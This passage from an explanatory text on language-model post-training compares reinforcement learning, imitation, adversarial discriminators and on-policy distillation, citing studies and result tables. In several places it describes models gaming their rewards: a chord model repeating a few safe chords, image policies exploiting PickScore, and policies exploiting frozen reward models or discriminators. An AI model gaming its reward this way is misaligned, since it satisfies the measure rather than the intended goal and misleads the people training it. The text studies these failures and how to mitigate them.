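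More cautious sampling doesn't fully explain the difference either. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. For two problems, they also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. These solutions were among the kinds the base model was most likely to write, though two problems are a small sample.

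The training can still be useful despite these results. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but someone who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Raising the success rate to 90% helps that person a lot, even if the model can't solve any new problems. The base model's lead only helps someone who can generate many answers and recognise the correct one. Single-attempt accuracy still had much room to improve. For each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

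It's also hard to say exactly what the base model can already do. It gives almost every text a little probability, so with enough attempts it would produce any solution, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing tokens at random would too. Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are feasible. They used at most about a thousand attempts for most comparisons, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

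### Replies to the ceiling

One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), questions the measure and counts an attempt as successful only if a language-model judge also accepts the reasoning. By this stricter measure, the trained model kept its lead on competition mathematics as the number of attempts grew. This conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found when they read solutions by hand, though they covered only a few dozen questions. The automatic judge could check far more, but it can also make mistakes.

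Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small reasoning model for much longer and on more kinds of tasks, including logic puzzles. It used a KL penalty and periodically reset the base model to the current policy, as GARDO later did for images. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On tasks it already did well, performance changed little or even fell at large k. Both results can be right, because Yue and colleagues studied mostly mathematics and programming, in which the base models were already extensively trained.

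*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes its title from Yue and colleagues' question and answers yes for training with a curriculum, a planned choice of problems. An example shows why the choice could matter. Suppose a problem takes six steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and has only a 0.1% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning on this problem alone would almost never have a success to reinforce. But if training on easier problems first raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 53% of the time. It can then solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts, even though the base model sometimes got each step right.

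References can help with problems that have no such easier versions. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, a method that alternates reinforcement learning with imitation on the hardest questions and so gives a model abilities that reinforcement learning alone does not. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) gives a possible reason for combining the two. It groups a model's solutions to mathematics problems into distinct paths of reasoning. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of wrong paths, while imitation of worked solutions increased the number of correct ones. If this holds generally, imitation first gives the model more correct paths, and reinforcement learning then removes many of the wrong ones.

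### Does imitation only memorise?

A model that does well on its training tasks may still fail when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this partly with a card game in which the player must combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With two kings, a three and an ace, the player could make 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 under the training rule, but would need, for example, 13 + 13 − 3 + 1 under the test rule. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better under the changed rule than they had before training, while models trained by imitation did worse. Imitation was still useful as a first stage in these experiments, because it taught the models to answer in a format that the scoring program could read.

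*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion, using the same game and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The instructions in such training always state the same rule, so a model can reach a low loss without using the instructions. When the instructions varied during training, imitation-trained models followed new versions of the rule. When the references also included worked reasoning, the models handled harder puzzles and matched or outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning.

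The second paper is evidence against the imitation loss itself being the cause of poor generalisation, since the same loss gave good results with different data. But it doesn't show that imitation and reinforcement learning generalise equally well from the same narrow data. In the card game, models trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the new rule without needing varied instructions. This may be because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the model already gives, and so does less damage to its ability to follow instructions.

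The older summarisation experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Stiennon and colleagues took models that had learned only from Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles. The reward-trained model scored 5.25 out of 7 and the imitation-trained model 4.41. The reward-trained model's summaries were also 48 characters longer on average. The extra length would account for between about a fifth and half of the difference in scores, depending on which model's relation between length and rating one uses.

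### Judging and producing

A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. Similarly, people can often recognise a good summary that they could not have written. In practice, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's comparisons often does better than DPO, which trains the policy directly on the same comparisons. The ease of checking doesn't obviously explain this difference. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own samples don't add any, so we would expect DPO to do just as well.

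In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy and colleagues consider several explanations and favour one that applies when judging outputs is simpler than producing them. In that case, a network can learn a good judge from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good producer. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, which excludes most of the policies the network could represent.

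For example, suppose there are 100 prompts with two possible answers each. A learner that treated every prompt separately would have 2¹⁰⁰ policies to choose from and would need at least 100 comparisons. Now suppose people judge every answer by the same one of eight features, such as whether it covers the main point. Three well-chosen comparisons could identify the feature, since each can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. A program could then find the better answer to each of the 100 prompts by scoring both answers on that feature.

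A network that learns directly from the comparisons could also discover the feature and apply it to every prompt. The explanation therefore holds only if the rule is harder to learn for writing than for judging. This is plausible for long outputs, because a writer has to make hundreds of choices that together satisfy the rule, while a judge sees the finished text. An experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports this. Training on fresh samples did better than training directly on the fixed comparisons for summaries of normal length, but not for two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge.

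The same reasoning may explain why training on BLEU did no better than longer imitation training in Chang and colleagues' chatbot experiment. BLEU scores an answer only by comparing it with a reference, so training on it doesn't involve learning a simpler rule for what makes an answer good.

Learning to judge is easier than learning to produce only if the judge learns the right rule. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model could detect important errors, preferring the original summary about 97% of the time over a version with people's roles swapped. But it preferred a post's title over the same title written twice only 58% of the time. Optimising too hard against a reward model exploits such weaknesses, which limits how much learning to judge can improve quality.

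Mathematics has some of the most reliable checks, because a program can verify every step of a formal proof. By 2026, AI systems had solved several open problems. Nobody had a reference solution for these, so the systems can't have copied one. But several parts of such a system may contribute to its success. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found a faster way to multiply certain matrices. Its language models propose programs, an automatic check scores them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. This search doesn't change the models' weights, so it is more like best-of-n sampling than reinforcement learning.

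The models used in such searches have also been trained to imitate a vast amount of mathematical writing, and most have gone through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A single solved problem therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to test a version of the model without that training on the same problems, with the same search method and amount of computation, and count the failures as well as the successes.

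## Imitation by reinforcement learning: discriminators and teachers as the reward

Reinforcement learning can also be used to imitate. The policy generates its own outputs, and the reward measures how closely they resemble the references, or how much probability a stronger model assigns to them. Because the policy trains on prefixes it generated itself, it avoids the mismatch that causes exposure bias. BLEU, which scores resemblance to the references with a fixed formula, is a crude reward of this kind. *Adversarial imitation* replaces the formula with a network that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from the references.

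### A judge that keeps learning

The network is called a *discriminator*. For each output y it gives a number D(y) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that y is a reference. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy generates a batch of outputs.
2. The discriminator scores them, and its scores become the reward.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.
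4. The discriminator trains on the new outputs and a batch of references, learning to give the outputs low scores and the references high ones.

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014. If P is the distribution of the references, the two networks play a game with the objective

min over π, max over D: E[log D(y)] over references from P + E[log(1 − D(y))] over outputs from π

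The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the policy to lower it. An image GAN can pass gradients from the discriminator through the image to the generator, but a language model has to learn from the discriminator's score by reinforcement learning.

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of references and outputs, its best possible verdict is

D(y) = P(y) / [P(y) + π(y)]

The table applies this to the three-answer example, where the human mix is 60/40/0.

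| Policy's shares of A, B and C | D(A) | D(B) | D(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40/0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 90/10/0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | – |
| 10/5/85 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0 |

When the policy produces B too rarely, the discriminator scores B higher than A, so the reward pushes the policy back towards the human mix. When the policy drifts to C, the discriminator trains on those outputs and learns that C is not a reference. A frozen reward model that overrates C would keep overrating it. Every answer scores 0.5 only when the policy matches the references, and the policy then can't increase its reward by changing.

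Many methods use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. With an optimal discriminator, this equals log(P/π), and its average over the policy's outputs is the negative reverse KL. Maximising this reward therefore minimises the policy's reverse KL from the references, even though P has no known formula.

The discriminator and the policy have to be updated together in small steps. If the discriminator stopped learning at the second row of the table, the policy's best response would be to answer B every time. A retrained discriminator would then give B 0.29 and A 1, and the policy would switch to A. This cycle could continue indefinitely, even with each network responding correctly to the other.

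A discriminator can also be too good. If it recognises every output of the policy, all the outputs in a group score close to zero and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. It may also recognise them by superficial signs, such as length or layout, and then the policy learns to copy the style of the references and not their quality. Between updates the discriminator is fixed, so the policy can exploit its errors until the next update.

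### Chords for a live musician

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. The model chooses a chord for each sixteenth note before it hears the melody note at that moment. Imitation alone works badly here because published songs rarely contain wrong notes or recoveries from them, so the model gets little training in recovering.

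Reinforcement learning gives it that practice. The main reward came from networks that judge whether a melody and a chord sequence belong together. Four rules subtracted points for invalid output, long silences, stopping early, and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. The objective also included a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. Even so, the policy learned to keep repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

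The researchers then added a discriminator whose only input is the chords. It can penalize monotonous sequences, which may fit the melody but don't resemble those in real songs. Realistic sequences that ignore the melody still lose the harmony reward.

The harmony score is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the current chord. The variety score is the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct patterns in a set. The last two columns use a collection of songs that none of the models trained on.

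| Chords | Harmony | Variety | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 | 29.5 | 0.36 | 16.4 |
| Harmony rewards and rules | 0.48 | 20.8 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| The same, with discriminator | 0.50 | 26.6 | 0.47 | 11.3 |
| Original songs | 0.73 | 27.9 | 0.78 | 11.0 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Averaged over three training runs, it raised variety from 20.9 to 25.5. With a version of GRPO, the increase was larger, from 16.9 to 26.6. The imitation-trained model was more varied than the songs themselves, especially on the new collection, which suggests that some of its variety came from poorly chosen chords. The Vendi score used an encoder from one of the reward networks, which is a weakness of the measurement.

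Wu and colleagues limited the discriminator's training to keep it from overpowering the policy. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its average reward to the policy, −log(1 − D), exceeded 1 over the last three updates. If all outputs scored the same, this threshold would correspond to a D of about 0.63. Over all 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator 67 times.

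Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords reduced variety to 23.5, possibly because the discriminator could then memorise particular songs. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.50 to 0.46. When the researchers removed the rules, the policy began to break the chord format, so safeguards besides the discriminator were still needed.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the imitation-trained model, the full method, and ReaLchords, an earlier model trained on harmony rewards. The full method had the highest average rating on all three questions. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for how quickly the system adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had. One musician said ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without the bonus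 for randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

### Images against reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. For their method, Adv-GRPO, they used Qwen-Image, a stronger image model, to generate eight reference images for each prompt.

In one version, the discriminator starts as the preference model PickScore and stays unchanged as long as the references score higher on average than the policy's images. When the policy's images score higher, the researchers take this as a sign that the policy is gaming PickScore, and they retrain the last two layers of its image network to prefer the references.

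A check for legible lettering is a fixed rule that can't be trained, so Adv-GRPO instead adds a score for similarity to the reference images. The score is computed with CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors. The reward in this part of Adv-GRPO therefore stays fixed during training. The table compares the methods on both scores. Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO used a separate training run for each score.

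| Training | PickScore | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Imitation of the references | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO on both rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Adv-GRPO scores almost the same as unrestrained reinforcement learning, so its benefit has to be judged from the images. Twelve raters compared pairs of images for 100 prompts per reward. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons after training on PickScore, and its aesthetics in 85.3% after training on legibility. The KL penalty looks worse here than in Flow-GRPO's own tests, where it hardly reduced the final scores, so its effect probably depends on its strength and the length of training.

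Some of the original bias remained. Compared with the untrained model, Adv-GRPO with PickScore did better on aesthetics but tended to have somewhat lower image quality, and the version trained on legibility did slightly worse on aesthetics.

Mao and colleagues then dropped the preference model. They trained a small classifier to distinguish references from outputs, using features from DINO, a frozen network that had already learned general visual features. The classifier scores the whole image and random patches of it. Raters preferred the results to the untrained model's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to those of plain imitation on both aesthetics and quality more than 70% of the time. Legibility rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, although the reward did not directly target lettering or object counts.

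The closest test of a reward updated during training against a fixed one compares the adversarial version with Flow-GRPO trained on a fixed DINO similarity to the references. Raters preferred the adversarial version's quality in 66.3% of comparisons and its aesthetics in 75.2%. However, the two rewards also measure different things, since DINO similarity measures how closely an image resembles particular references, while the discriminator measures whether it is the same kind of image.

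The same method can make Stable Diffusion 3 generate anime or science fiction pictures if the references are in that style. This is useful for customisation, but it also shows how readily the policy learns style from a discriminator, including any look the references share that has nothing to do with quality.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

Adversarial imitation also suits reasoning models because a discriminator only needs to see the answer. The references often contain only answers, and computing the probability of an answer would require summing over all the reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that when the policy is optimal for the current reward under a KL penalty, the likelihood of the expert answers can be increased by raising their reward and lowering the reward of the policy's answers, which is how a discriminator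 is trained.

Their method, RARO, gives one language model both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer in unknown order, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
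| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic does best to declare a tie when it gives each answer less than a 55% chance of being the expert's. This option matters late in training, when the policy may give the same answer as the expert. Without it, the critic could only guess, which would reward the policy at random.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a set of varied mathematics problems. The third task is writing poetry. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each of about 40,000 published poems, and the poems served as the expert answers. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human one.

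| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, expert's answer preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the expert's answer as reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic check of answers as reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

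RARO was the best method that used only expert answers, but training with a reliable check did better where one existed, by a small margin on Countdown and by nearly nine points on DeepMath. The imitation baseline learned answers without reasoning, so the table doesn't show how RARO would compare with imitation of good worked solutions. RARO's advantage over imitation also depends on having enough tokens to reason. With 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1% of the Countdown puzzles, fewer than imitation, and with 4,096 it solved 61.3%, while imitation stayed at 40.7%.

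The poetry result is a large improvement, although GPT-5 still chose the human poem three times out of four. No human readers judged the poems, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-5's preferences. But the critic learned from published poems, not from GPT-5's ratings, so the policy could not train directly on those preferences.

After training, the critic can also help select among the model's answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

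### What keeps the game from breaking down

RARO needed several precautions, and the experiments without them show how a judge that changes during training can fail. With the full method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% on DeepMath.

A critic trained only on the latest answers stops detecting earlier tricks, and the policy can return to them. The researchers therefore took half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all past answers. Without this store, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. The critic eventually labeled every pair a tie, and accuracy was only 35.4%.

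When the critic had to output a verdict without reasoning first, it also labeled every comparison a tie, and accuracy was 35.9%. A critic that judged single answers without the expert's beside them gave much noisier rewards and led to an accuracy of 36.9%. Removing the tie option led to 38.6%.

Even with the full method, the policy's and critic's rewards on poetry fluctuated during training, as did the policy's scores on held-out prompts, despite an overall improvement. Cai and colleagues leave open whether these fluctuations reflect a real variety of good poems or instability. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with an automatic check, and RARO needed more steps because the critic must first learn its task.

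In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) try to keep the discriminator from relying on style. Their references include the expert's reasoning, so a discriminator trained only to separate expert texts from the policy's can succeed by recognising how the expert writes. They therefore also count the policy's solutions as good examples when the final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are policy solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with inserted errors. Both groups contain both styles, so style is much less help in separating them.

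This is close to rewarding exact matches with the reference answer, and it works only where answers can be compared that way, so it would not help with poems.

On arithmetic, medical and general knowledge questions, with three models on each, the method beat imitation of the expert solutions in seven of nine cases. The gains were large in arithmetic and mostly under two points elsewhere. Accuracy depended heavily on how often the discriminator gave a score. For Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic, imitation reached 70.1%. The method reached 85.8% with one score at the end of each solution, 78.8% with one every 15 tokens, and 38.4% with one at every token. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with a score at every token to the discriminator's mistakes on single tokens, which add noise to the reward.

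They also warn against using the discriminator's accuracy to monitor training. When it falls to 50%, the policy may have become as good as the expert, or the discriminator may have stopped working, and only a separate test of the policy can distinguish the two cases. In some of their runs, the learned reward rose and the discriminator's accuracy fell, but the policy did not solve more problems.

### Imitation with a look ahead

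Two related methods use references to restrain a reward without training a second network. The first is inverse soft-Q learning, which Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted to language models. It needs only the fixed references, with no outputs from the policy. In simplified form, its loss is

−Σₜ log π(yₜ) + λ Σₜ (Qₜ − Vₜ₊₁)²

The first sum is the ordinary imitation loss. Qₜ is the network's raw score for the reference token at position t, before rescaling into probabilities. Vₜ₊₁ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the raw scores at the next position, and is zero after the last token.

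Adding the same number to every raw score at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary imitation does not constrain the overall level of the scores. The second sum makes this level, V, a forecast of the reward still to come. Q − V is then the reward the token itself must have for the expert's choice to make sense. Keeping these rewards small links each token's score to what follows it.

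In the three-answer example, with each answer a single token, the extra term makes the scores of A and B more alike. The best policy shifts from 60/40 to about 58/42 with λ = 0.1 and 53/47 with λ = 1, and C stays at zero. So the term increases variety among the references without making other answers more likely. In experiments with Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that the method retained more diversity than ordinary imitation at a given level of task performance.

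*Reward calibration* keeps an ordinary reward model but trains the policy to match the score of a human demonstration for the same prompt, instead of maximizing the score (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2024, *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). If the penalty is the squared difference between the two scores, answers A and B, which score 0.7 like the demonstrations, have no penalty. C scores 0.9 and has a penalty of 0.04, so the reward model's error now lowers C's reward.

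On three language tasks, this method performed about as well as carefully tuned KL penalties while reducing over-optimisation. But because the method uses only the score, it would not penalise a bad answer that happens to score 0.7. It would also penalise an answer that scores 0.9 because it is better than what people wrote, so the protection against C also limits how good the answers can get.

### A teacher that grades every token

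A discriminator has to estimate how probable an output would be under the distribution of the references. If the references come from another language model, that model can simply report the probability. *On-policy distillation* uses this. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token. If T stands for the teacher, the loss is

E[Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

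where the average runs over the student's own answers y. This is reverse KL, computed after every prefix the student has written. Some implementations use only the token that the student chose and give it the reward log T(yₜ) − log π(yₜ), which has the same average.

If the student is translating "chat noir" again and writes "black dog", it might give "dog" a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives it 0.1%. The reward for "dog" is then log(0.001/0.5), or −6.2, while the reward for "black" is about zero because both models gave it similarly high probabilities. An exact-match reward would mark the whole answer wrong without indicating which word was at fault.

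The teacher can score all the tokens in one pass, as in teacher forcing, so it never has to generate text. But this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and normally the teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens. Most commercial models don't give enough access for this. For such models, *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) returns to a discriminator, which compares the student's answers with the teacher's.

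The best-known comparison of training compute is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already been trained to imitate its teachers' outputs, continued its training in two ways, and tested both results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
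| Imitation of teachers' outputs | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better with a tenth of the computation. Reinforcement learning did not change the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, while distillation raised it slightly. The competition has only 30 problems, so that difference is a single problem. The GPU hours also exclude the computation used to produce the teachers, which had gone through reinforcement learning.

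Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, reported a similar saving in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). Its student rose from 60% to 70% on the same competition in about 150 updates. Extrapolating from shorter imitation runs, the company estimated that further imitation would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate the teacher's answers.

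These compute savings help explain the branching recipe of 2026, which trains specialists and then a single student. The search for good answers takes a lot of compute but happens only once for each specialty, and the student learns the results from detailed grades.

The student gains little from odd outputs, because outputs that are improbable under the teacher lower its reward. But the teacher is frozen, and it scores the student's tokens after prefixes that it might never generate itself. If the student makes an arithmetic mistake, a teacher that tends to continue from a wrong number, as the record-counting model did, will assign high probability to the steps that follow from the mistake. Many implementations also penalize each token only for the disagreement at that token, as GRPO's penalty does. Because the loss is a reverse KL, a student too small to match the teacher will tend to drop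 some kinds of answer.

The loss reaches zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so the teacher's performance limits the student's. If the teacher gives a brilliant answer one time in a million, training pushes the student to give it equally rarely, however good it is. Through skill selection, a student can become better overall than any one of its teachers if each teacher is the best in its own field. To surpass the teacher within a field, however, the student needs another signal, such as a reward for correct answers.
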